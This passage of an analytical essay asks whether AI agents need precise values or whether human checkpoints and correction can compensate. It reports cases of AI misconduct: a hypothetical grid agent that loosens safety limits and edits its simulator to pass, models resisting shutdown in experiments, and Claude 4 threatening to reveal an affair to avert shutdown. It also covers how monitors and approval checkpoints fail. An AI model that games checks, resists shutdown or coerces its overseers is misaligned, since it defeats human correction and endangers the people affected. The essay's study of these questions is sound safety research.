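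A second version of the theorem relaxes the assumption that one outcome's value reveals nothing about another's. It sorts outcomes into groups whose members are equally good, and assumes only that the values of different groups are unrelated. The bound then depends on how attainable a whole group is. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps the designer, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

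If they are not, the bound can fall sharply. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is 63 per cent, so the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. A designer who would be equally happy with any of many outcomes may therefore need to specify much less than the theorem suggests.

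The argument also requires that what people value be unrelated to what is attainable. This is doubtful, because the outcomes an agent can reach often resemble the present, which people have long shaped to their liking. Marklund and colleagues themselves observe that the current state of the world carries information about what people want. An agent could use this information to fill some of the gaps in its goal.

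### The agent that runs the energy grid

The main example in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* is a hypothetical coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. The utility company rewards it for reducing the number of outages and for passing periodic simulations of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent reduces shutdowns by loosening the limits, then alters the simulator so that the new code still passes. It earns an excellent score, but its changes put the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

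The plan could take as few as two code changes, whereas the agents in the Bun port made 695 commits in an hour without comparable danger. A less capable agent might never have connected the safety limits with its score. An agent that made random edits would rarely have got a change past the company's reviewers.

Checkpoints could still have helped. An engineer who read both changes before they took effect could have rejected them, and version control could have restored the old limits at any time before the blackout. But the company also relied on the simulations to reveal mistakes, and the agent had both a reason and the ability to alter them. An engineer who looked only at the results would have approved the code.

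### Why random behaviour is safe, and some capability is useful

Marklund and colleagues conclude that danger comes from competence rather than incompetence, but they partly assume this. In their simple case, they stipulate that a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random attainable outcome. They justify this by arguing that an agent without skill, like the robot that falls over, can't change the world much in any direction.

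*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* acknowledges, however, that random actions could do great harm in some environments. A coding agent with unrestricted access to a company's live database may be in such an environment, since a single stray command could delete the database. Incompetence is then dangerous too, and the number of unchecked actions matters again.

In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues call their earlier definition of catastrophe "problematic" because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal could achieve in a particular environment. They now instead compare an agent's performance with the value of deploying no agent and the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with human wishes. In a toy example, deploying no agent scores about 7.8 and the simple course of events scores 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 has undone half the benefit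 that would exist without it. The change doesn't invalidate the theorem's proof, but it weakens the connection between the old threshold and what people would ordinarily call a catastrophe.

If competence creates the danger, limiting competence should reduce it. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts by giving equal probability to each policy that is best for someone who knows nothing. It then shifts towards policies that score high on P by multiplying each policy's probability by e^(λ × score) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. λ measures how strongly the agent optimises. As long as some of the starting policies may really be better than others, then however few bits P is allowed, there is a P and a λ above zero for which the agent beats the contemporary value.

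Suppose there are a million starting policies. Half are useless, with a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy score of 0. All but one of the rest are mildly useful, with a true reward of 0.7 and a proxy score of 1. The remaining one exploits a loophole, with a true reward of 0 and a proxy score of 10.

| λ | Chance that the agent exploits the loophole | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 per cent | 0.60 |
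| 0.5 | 0.01 per cent | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.2 per cent | 0.64 |
| 2 | 99 per cent | 0.01 |

Some optimisation helps, but doubling λ from 1 to 2 makes the worst policy almost certain. The setting with the best average in the table still has a 1.2 per cent chance of exploiting the loophole, which might be unacceptable if that did irreversible harm.

Goldilocks' Law doesn't give developers a stopping point for optimisation. The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of R plus random noise, and needs only a very small λ. A proxy fitted to human choices may contain systematic errors rather than random noise. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a model close to its pretrained version or by ending its training early. Marklund and colleagues point out that such limits also reduce the good a system can do.

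### Goals that people can revise

The theorem concerns a goal that the designer fixes in advance and that scores only outcomes. The case for frequent correction assumes neither condition, because a manager who reviews an agent's work can change its instructions and can judge each action itself when deciding whether to approve it. For example, she can refuse to let an agent edit a safety simulator even if she hasn't worked out what would happen to the grid.

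Marklund and colleagues recognise both differences. They contrast consequentialist goals with deontological ones, which judge actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people. They also suggest that designers could keep updating P by giving feedback while the agent works and by answering its questions, and that the agent could learn what the designers want from its environment. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

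The simple case suggests how much a well-timed question could reduce the number of bits needed. The designer needed 2.3 million bits because she had to prepare for a million possible groups of attainable outcomes. If the agent first finds out which group is attainable and then asks her to choose, the same bound falls to about 2.3 bits. This works only if she can recognise a good outcome and the agent describes the options accurately and waits for her answer. Whether an agent with imprecise values would describe them accurately and wait is a question about corrigibility.

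It is also unclear how far the theorem applies to the agents companies deploy now. Developers often train a model with reinforcement learning, stop early and then freeze it. Marklund and colleagues concede that a frozen model doesn't explicitly optimise an outcome-based goal when people use it, although it might behave as if it did. They call it an important open problem to determine when frozen systems are safe.

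### What an agent can achieve between checkpoints

Defenders of the opposing view can answer that revising a goal helps only if it happens before the irreversible step. The agent's goal is fixed between revisions, so until the next one the agent is in much the same position as the one in the theorem. The utility company can rewrite its agent's goal after a blackout, but that won't undo the harm the blackout caused.

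In the counting model, more frequent checkpoints may do little to offset greater capability. Suppose an agent takes eight irreversible actions between checkpoints, and greater capability multiplies the possible loss from each by a thousand. The tolerable error rate then falls by a factor of a thousand. More frequent checkpoints can reduce the irreversible actions per interval from eight to one, which offsets a factor of eight at most.

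But strong optimisation of a slightly wrong goal doesn't always do lasting harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that can earn a large reward only by first taking a step with a reward of −1. After each success, it has to wait a long time before trying again. If the large reward is 100 and the average wait is 100 steps, an agent with the right goal earns about 0.97 per step.

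Suppose the proxy wrongly awards 5 points for the unpleasant step. Such errors can arise when developers learn a goal from human choices, because people often choose something for what it leads to rather than for its own sake. An agent maximising this proxy stays at the unpleasant step forever and loses 1 point each time, which is the worst possible average. A supervisor who checked every 50 steps would lose only about 50 points before she could move the agent on to the reward of 100. The small error therefore produces the worst possible policy, but the harm builds up slowly and can be stopped because nothing prevents recovery.

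The argument therefore depends on whether checkpoints limit what a capable agent can achieve between them. If a far more capable agent had done the Bun port on the same separate branch, and the confinement had held, its values would not have needed to be very precise until somebody merged its work. If the agent could have broken out, or written a harmful flaw that no reviewer would notice, the review schedule would have offered little protection.

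Researchers could test this by giving agents of increasing capability the same imperfect goal, tools and checkpoints, and measuring how much irreversible harm each does in a simulated company. If the harm stays roughly constant as capability rises, the checkpoints are limiting it. If the harm rises steeply even with a checkpoint after every few actions, capability does set the precision needed for those agents. METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than other public models is only weak evidence here, because the models differ in more than capability and the cheating happened in tests.

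The researchers would also have to establish why each failure happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) emphasises that unintended harm can come from poor execution as well as from the effective pursuit of a flawed goal. If the grid agent loosened a safety limit because it misread a unit of measurement, a more capable agent would probably have avoided the mistake. But a more capable agent might have loosened the limit sooner and hidden it better if the purpose was to raise its score.

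## The case that correction itself depends on precise values

One objection to relying on checkpoints is that frequent correction can't make up for imprecise values, because correction works only if the agent cooperates. A manager can refuse a bad payment only if the agent asks her first, and she can halt a faulty agent only if it stops when she tells it to. She also judges its work largely from its own reports, so they have to be true. An agent with badly wrong values may not ask, stop or report truthfully.

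In the counting model, approval that caught 90 per cent of errors raised the tolerable error rate from 0.13 to 1.3 per cent, provided the agent always asked for approval. If it fails to ask about a tenth of the actions it would get wrong, the human catches only 81 per cent of the errors, and the tolerable rate drops to about 0.66 per cent. If it fails to ask about half of them, the rate drops to 0.23 per cent. A systematic value error makes such failures likely, because an agent that gives no weight to duplicate payments, for example, has no reason to mention that it is about to make one.

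Even if the objection is right, an agent's values need to be precise only on the matters that correction depends on. An agent that reports truthfully, stops when told and asks before high-impact actions can be wrong about much else, because its principals can correct those mistakes. Its goal may then need far fewer bits of information about what they want. But the agent must get these few matters right even in rare cases. A user might tell it to stop only once in a thousand tasks, and good average performance on the other 999 is little evidence of what it will do then.

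### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the standard definition of a corrigible agent. Such an agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. If safety measures break, it repairs them or at least tells the programmers. When it modifies itself or builds other agents, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it.

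Soares and colleagues expected most goal-directed agents to lack this property by default. An agent whose goal is to pay as many invoices as possible will pay fewer if somebody switches it off or gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both, even without a survival instinct.

"Corrigibility" studies a small version of the correction problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button. Its programmers have written a goal that may be flawed, and they want to add an incentive to shut down. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, without trying to prevent or cause the press. Any agents it builds should obey the button too. Until somebody presses the button, the agent should pursue its original goal.

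The simplest approach is to give the agent a fixed reward, c, for shutting down once somebody has pressed the button. Suppose the agent expects to score 10 if it keeps working, and the chance of a press is 50 per cent. It can cut that chance to 10 per cent by misleading its programmers, but the effort lowers its score for working to 9. Its expected score is 5 + 0.5c if it is honest and 8.1 + 0.1c if it misleads them, so it will mislead them whenever c is below 7.75. If the same effort would instead raise the chance of a press to 90 per cent, it will do that whenever c is above 10.25. An agent that couldn't reach the button might do harm on purpose so that somebody would press it.

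The reward therefore has to lie between 7.75 and 10.25. If the agent loses only 0.1 points by manipulating people, the range shrinks to between about 9.78 and 10.03. An agent that is better at manipulation presumably loses fewer points by it, so its programmers have to set the reward more precisely. Picking out the narrower range from the numbers between 0 and 20 still takes fewer than seven bits of information. But the right reward changes as the agent works. If good luck raises its expected score from 10 to 20, a reward of 10 gives it a strong reason to keep people away from the button.

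Soares and colleagues also examined utility indifference, a technique that keeps adjusting the reward so that the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. Such an agent shuts down on request, and it won't give up any reward to change the chance of a press in the ways just described. However, it plans as if nobody will ever press the button. If it writes software to run heavy machinery, it won't accept any inconvenience to make the machinery obey the button as well.

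The agent may also arrange its own shutdown after bad luck. Suppose it scores 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The agent considers only the cases in which the button stays unpressed, so it values this plan at 10.

Soares and colleagues argued that a penalty for deception wouldn't solve the problem either. An agent with a reason to deceive its programmers would look for methods that the penalty's definition of deception didn't cover. They wanted an agent that never had such a reason, but they knew of no way to build one. They also found the meaning of "shut down" unclear. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it stopped all its machinery at once, which is why practical guidance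 recommends a graceful shutdown.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved a related theorem from general assumptions about an agent's preferences. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, it will reliably try to prevent the button press, and if it prefers shutdown, it will cause the press. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request gives the agent evidence that carrying on may do harm. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also prefer obeying a request to ignoring it, just as Thorstad's dog wants to eat something he has found but drops it when asked.

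Thorstad accepts that correction depends on the agent's values, but disputes how precise they must be. He thinks an agent that doesn't always do what people want is very different from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. In his view, anyone who expects the second kind of agent must explain why it would care so little about what people want.

Thornley and others have tried to remove the incentive by training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad points out a drawback, which is that in a simple game where an agent can prolong its run and collect more coins, an agent trained this way chooses at random between a short run and a long one, however many extra coins the long run offers.

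### Deferring because of uncertainty

An agent might accept correction because it knows that it could be wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that aims only to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The agent has an action in mind, and it can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off.

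Suppose an agent is considering whether to cancel a supplier's contract, which would either gain its principal 10 or cost her 10, and is 70 per cent confident that she would gain. Acting at once is then worth (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 10) = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent waits for the principal to decide and she never makes mistakes, she will let it go ahead only when cancelling is right, so waiting is worth 7. If she makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time, whichever choice is right, waiting is worth 6. If she is wrong 40 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 3, which is less than the 4 from acting at once, so the agent does better to act.

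| Agent's confidence | Act at once | Wait, human never wrong | Wait, human wrong 10 per cent of the time | Wait, human wrong 40 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 95 per cent | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| 100 per cent | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

If p is the agent's confidence and e the human's error rate, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e). When p is at least a half, the agent gains by waiting only if

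e < 1 − p.

The agent defers only if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. An agent that is certain never gains by deferring, and it loses if the human makes any mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove both this result about certainty and the general result for an error-free human.

Sometimes an agent should not defer. A car driving a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the child an off switch. The danger is that an agent may be overconfident. Suppose that the agent in the contract example is 95 per cent confident but right only 60 per cent of the time, and that its principal is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Because it is so confident, the agent acts at once, which on average brings her 2 instead of the 5 that waiting would have brought.

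This requires only limited precision, because the agent may often be wrong about what people want as long as it accurately estimates how often. Designers can't avoid the need for an accurate estimate by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent that doubts everything accomplishes little. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness is larger when the agent has more actions to choose from.

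They also considered a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their formula, somebody who errs 10 per cent of the time on decisions worth 10 errs only about 0.14 per cent of the time on decisions worth 30. An agent that assumes this will defer more readily on important decisions. But people can get an important decision wrong because they don't understand it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the agent might have, and finds that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics. A designer would still have to ensure that the agent estimated those statistics correctly.

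The off-switch model also assumes that the agent can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the agent had another way to learn them, it might gain by disabling the switch, learning what it needs to know and then deciding.

Uncertainty doesn't make an agent correctable if the agent is uncertain about the wrong question. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that maximises people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The system might want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anybody who tried to stop it drugging them, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right goal. This is a systematic value error in the part of the agent that is meant to learn from correction.

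### Does approximate corrigibility correct itself?

Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, was more optimistic. He considered an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including her preference that it accept correction. Such an agent turns off when she presses the button because that is what she wants. It doesn't need a very accurate model of her to predict that she wants this, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her.

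A roughly corrigible agent can also predict that its overseer would want its remaining faults repaired, so it will help her repair them. It will also try to build successors that share her preferences rather than its own distorted version of them. Christiano concluded that developers only need to land somewhere in a broad "basin of attraction", from which the system and its overseers will move towards acceptable values together.

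Christiano contrasted this with an agent that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values and thinks correction serves them. If its values differ even slightly from hers, it may decide that correction no longer serves its own and become her adversary. In his view, how precisely an agent's values must be aligned therefore depends on why it cooperates.

He also said that his argument mostly concerns situations like those in the agent's training. A system that learns to be corrigible there may not be corrigible elsewhere, and learned corrigibility can't be the only protection against such failures. He accepted that some small changes to a system could push it out of the basin.

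*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that developers can repeatedly find, diagnose and repair only the problems they can see, and that the most important failures are not among them. The essay compares developers to a shipbuilder who can test a new design only on a lake but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builder can find and fix leaks and drag on the lake, but he has to predict the effects of rust and extreme waves from theory.

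Habits that make an AI system look corrigible might not survive a period in which it carries out long research projects, learns from them, improves its own design and thinks hard about its goals. For example, it might defer to its overseer only while it believes that she knows more than it does. And if developers train it not to show a particular bad behaviour, they may not know whether they have removed the cause or only taught it to avoid the behaviour during tests.

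A hypothetical system with 100 faults, of which tests can reveal 90, illustrates the dispute. Suppose each round of testing and retraining removes half of the faults that tests can still reveal. After five rounds, about three of those 90 remain, so the system looks almost perfect, but it still has all ten hidden faults. If the system detects and reports a tenth of its remaining hidden faults in each round, about six are left. If instead a tenth of the apparent repairs only conceal a fault, there are nearly 19 hidden faults, almost twice as many as at the start.

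One commenter on the essay asked why a system couldn't notice a problem as it emerged and report it while it was still willing to help. The essay's author agreed that this could happen when the change was gradual, but expected many changes to be too quick or too messy for even the system itself to catch. In another exchange, the comparison was to losing a religious faith, which often happens in stages, so a pastor sometimes has time to intervene.

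To test Christiano's view, researchers could give a model a known flaw, let it work in unfamiliar conditions and count how often it reports the flaw before anybody else finds it. They would then have to retrain the model and test it in conditions that the new training didn't cover, to see whether they had removed the cause. The critic would need to identify flaws that can pass every available test, and show both that they are likely in the models developers train and that a model with such a flaw would be likely to turn against correction before reporting it. The essay gives plausible examples from human psychology, but its author concedes that a search for possible flaws may exaggerate the risk.

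### Misjudging which actions matter

An agent may want its principals to correct it and still be unsafe because it doesn't know when to consult them. Suppose an AI purchasing agent signs a contract that binds its owner for ten years. It would have asked her first if it had thought the contract was important, but it mistook the contract for routine paperwork. She will still be bound by the contract even though the agent reports the signature truthfully and stops as soon as she tells it to.

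One reply is that recognising an important decision is much easier than making it well. The agent might need great expertise to know which ten-year contract to sign, but only a simple rule to notice that ten years is a long time or that cancellation is expensive. It could then ask before doing anything that is hard to reverse or uses a lot of resources, which again reduces the number of matters on which it must be precise. The agent could still miss actions that look minor but have large consequences, and how well agents recognise these is an empirical question.

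### Corrigibility as the only goal

The agents that Soares and colleagues studied had a useful goal and an added incentive to accept shutdown, and the two conflicted. In 2024 Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, proposed removing the conflict by making corrigibility an agent's only goal, an approach he calls Corrigibility as Singular Target, or CAST. Such an agent would fetch coffee or repair software because its principal wanted it to. It would not value the coffee for its own sake, so the coffee would give it no reason to resist when she told it to stop.

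*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes an agent whose goal would be to empower its principal without manipulating her. Harms also expects a basin of attraction, in which a nearly corrigible agent does little to protect its own values, so its principal can keep changing it until it is fully corrigible.

The proposal would make the agent's goal shorter to specify, because the agent would not need a full account of human values. It would still need a precise idea of who its principal is and what counts as manipulation. The essay also notes that an agent helping its principal design its successor may have an incentive to let her make certain mistakes, and that only its aversion to manipulating her holds it back. A perfectly corrigible agent would also do harm for a principal who wanted harm, which is a reason to choose its principals carefully.

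According to Wilbin, who interviewed Harms, developers could reward models for behaviour such as being willing to shut down or give up power. Harms told him that essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal, not even a benchmark or a training run, so nobody knows whether training would produce the single goal that CAST requires or only behaviour that resembles it.

### Do current models stop when told to?

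When a model doesn't stop, it may have the wrong values, or it may have misunderstood its instructions or the limits of its authority. If it also does something that the surrounding system should have made impossible, its containment has failed. Only cases of wrong values directly support the objection that correction depends on precise values, though a misunderstanding can be just as harmful.

Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down, and they counted it as resisting if it still went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

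In this version, nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown. Adding that instruction reduced the rate of resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When Schlatter and colleagues added that the models should allow shutdown even if their work was unfinished, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. When they gave shutdown priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent.

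Google DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda then told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they gave the models a reason for the shutdown, even though that reason was replacement by a more capable system. This suggests that much of the original resistance came from unclear instructions. Thorstad adds that the experiment involved a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model.

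He also discusses a result that misunderstanding is less likely to explain. In a 2025 experiment, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails implying that a supervisor was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The situation was artificial, but the model identified the person who could correct it and tried to coerce him.

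In a more recent test, reported in *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took records of agents doing software work, cut them off at various points, inserted a request to stop and recorded how a model responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their authorised operator. Refusing to stop, postponing it or carrying on with the task counted as non-compliance.

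Across seven models and 63,000 tests, non-compliance was 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. It was 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat, which consists of recorded sessions with real developers. In a smaller set of runs, the models had no way to check who had sent the request. Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop requests in data that the agents read while working, again without a signature check. Here, stopping was the mistake. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 were:

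| Model | Ignored or refused a genuine request, with signature check | Ignored or refused a genuine request, without check | Stopped for a false request, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 per cent | 47.5 per cent | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 per cent | 6.7 per cent | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 per cent | 29.1 per cent | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 per cent | 4.0 per cent | 26 of 32 |
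| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 per cent | 7.3 per cent | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3 per cent | 3.7 per cent | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 per cent | 23.0 per cent | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature check, the models that obeyed genuine requests most often also tended to obey false ones. An agent that stops for anybody is easy to sabotage, so it also needs a way to tell whom to obey. The signature check provided much of this from outside the model, and non-compliance fell sharply for most models. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored or refused nearly a quarter of the unverifiable requests but none of the verifiable ones, which suggests that it failed to comply because of doubt about the sender rather than unwillingness to stop.

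Biyani and colleagues used another model to sort the reasons agents gave for not stopping. On Terminal-Bench 2, in 39 per cent of the non-compliant responses, the agent called the request suspicious, although few of those agents had used the signature check. In another 22 per cent, the agent put the task first, which looks more like a value error. On SWE-chat, agents put the task first in 26 per cent of such responses, and in 18.5 per cent they agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing, apparently by mistake. On SWE-bench, agents gave no reason in about half. An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, so these shares are only a rough guide.

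Some agents carried on even after they had confirmed that the request was genuine. On SWE-chat, this accounted for 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses, or just under 1 per cent of all tests. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. Putting the task ahead of stopping is a small value error that would do little harm in a software repair, but could do a great deal if the unfinished step were a bank transfer.

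A manager can repeat a request that the agent ignores. If the agent ignores 1.4 per cent of requests and each failure is independent, it will ignore two in a row only about 0.02 per cent of the time. But if it ignores a request because it always puts a nearly finished task first, it will ignore the second request too. The experiment can't show which kind of failure is more common, because each test recorded the response to only one request.

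Biyani and colleagues tested only whether models comply with a request once it arrives, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would score perfectly. They also tested only goals given to the models in their instructions, and a goal acquired by accident in training might produce stronger resistance. Models may also behave better if they recognise a test. Other AI models, acting as judges, gave the SWE-chat transcripts an average 79 per cent chance of being tests, about the same as they gave transcripts of real use. They gave transcripts from the two benchmarks average chances of about 95 and 97.5 per cent.

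### A model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures outside such experiments. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its evaluations had missed, and it paused access to the model. It explained that a model that persists at a task has more opportunities to take unwanted actions, much as a larger n raises the expected loss in the counting model.

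If a model runs on a company's computers, the company can withdraw access to it without the model's agreement. This relies much less on the model's values than asking it to stop does. But somebody has to notice the failures first, and withdrawing access can't undo any irreversible harm they have already caused.

OpenAI's remedies fit more than one cause. Before restoring limited access, it built new evaluations and improved the model's alignment on long tasks, which could help with either wrong values or a poor understanding of what users had authorised. It also began to monitor whole sequences of actions and gave users more visibility and control, which would help contain a model whatever the reason for its behaviour. Developers could separate the causes by asking a model whether it was authorised to take an action before giving it the chance to do so. If it answered wrongly, it would need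 a better understanding of its limits. If it answered correctly but took an unauthorised action anyway, its values would be the more likely problem.

OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behaviour, so developers also need close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause a model or roll it back. This supports using checkpoints for a model whose values nobody can fully verify. But OpenAI also improved the model's alignment before letting people use it again.

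## Whether human checkpoints catch mistakes, and whether an agent can decide when to ask

A human can stop a mistake at a checkpoint, but she may fail to. In the counting model, she is assumed to catch 90 per cent of errors. Companies that sell agents have published data on how people supervise them, mostly in software development. In the one large experiment among these data, people caught far fewer than 90 per cent of the errors.

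### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow whole sessions, but nearly all the work is software engineering. The API covers many more kinds of work, but Anthropic can examine only single tool calls, such as one command or one message, and can't tell how they fit together. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic had Claude classify the data rather than have people read it.

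At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

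Anthropic thinks users are changing how they supervise agents. Someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch it and step in when something goes wrong. Data from Anthropic's staff fit this view. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These users may have stepped in less because there was less to correct.

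The same figures could mean that supervision is weakening. Anthropic reports the rises in automatic approval and interruptions separately, so the two rises may come from different users. If 40 per cent of experienced users' turns ran on automatic approval with nobody watching, and users interrupted 15 per cent of the rest, the overall interruption rate would still be 9 per cent. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more interruptions even if nobody watched more closely.

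Many interruptions have little to do with mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction 32 per cent of the time. In 17 per cent of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone. If these shares hold for experienced users, those users correct Claude or give it missing context in about 3 per cent of turns.

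The API data show less human involvement in more complex work. Claude found signs of human involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, and Anthropic classed only 0.8 per cent of all the actions as irreversible.

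Even if users watch as closely as Anthropic suggests, interrupting an agent can't undo an irreversible action it has already taken. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and review it before release. In fields where checking an agent's output takes as much expertise as producing it, users may move from approving actions to monitoring them more slowly, or in a different way.

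### How often people approve a dangerous command

The number of interruptions can't show which reading is right without a count of the mistakes that users missed. Acceptance rates have the same weakness. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97 per cent. Most of those prompts were probably for harmless actions.

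Anthropic commissioned an experiment to count directly how many mistakes people miss. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. Testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

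If human approval catches 13.6 per cent of mistakes, the tolerable error rate in the counting model rises from about 0.13 per cent to about 0.15 per cent, rather than to 1.3 per cent.

The testers were working in a test environment, where they had less to lose than a developer protecting her own database. That may have made them less careful, though knowing they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect. Some of the decline over a session may also reflect differences between people, since testers who click through prompts quickly see more of them. Anthropic used the result to justify a change to its own product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

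People do seem to scrutinise some requests. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Plans come up less often than permission prompts and are easier to compare with what the user wanted. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes either.

If attention declines as prompts accumulate, asking more often may not catch any more mistakes. The agent in the counting model performs 1,000 actions, eight of them irreversible. Suppose one company uses a narrow rule that produces 40 prompts and covers only three of the eight, while another requires approval for all 1,000 actions. Suppose also that users catch 17 per cent of errors during their first 50 prompts and 5 per cent after that, and that the irreversible actions are spread evenly over the job.

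| | Narrow rule | Approval for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 40 | 1,000 |
| Irreversible actions covered | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average catch rate for those actions | 17 per cent | 5.6 per cent |
| Share of all irreversible errors caught | 6.4 per cent | 5.6 per cent |

The second company asks 25 times as often and still catches slightly fewer errors. If its users caught 90 per cent of the errors they were shown, however many prompts they had seen, it would catch 90 per cent of the irreversible errors, compared with 34 per cent for the first company. The value of extra checkpoints therefore depends on whether people can keep paying attention to them.

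Users can also turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

### Replacing the human reviewer with a classifier

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI model examines actions that could do damage and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

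The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It stops errors from taking effect, though it isn't a checkpoint, because no human looks at the action. At that catch rate, the tolerable error rate would be about 1.1 per cent, close to what the counting model predicted for human approval.

Human approval would have added little to the classifier. The classifier let 116 of the commands through, and the testers had refused only six of those, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

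The classifier has done worse on Claude's real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which Claude had gone further than Anthropic's employees wanted, and an earlier version of the classifier missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. Anthropic wrote that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviewed every action carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

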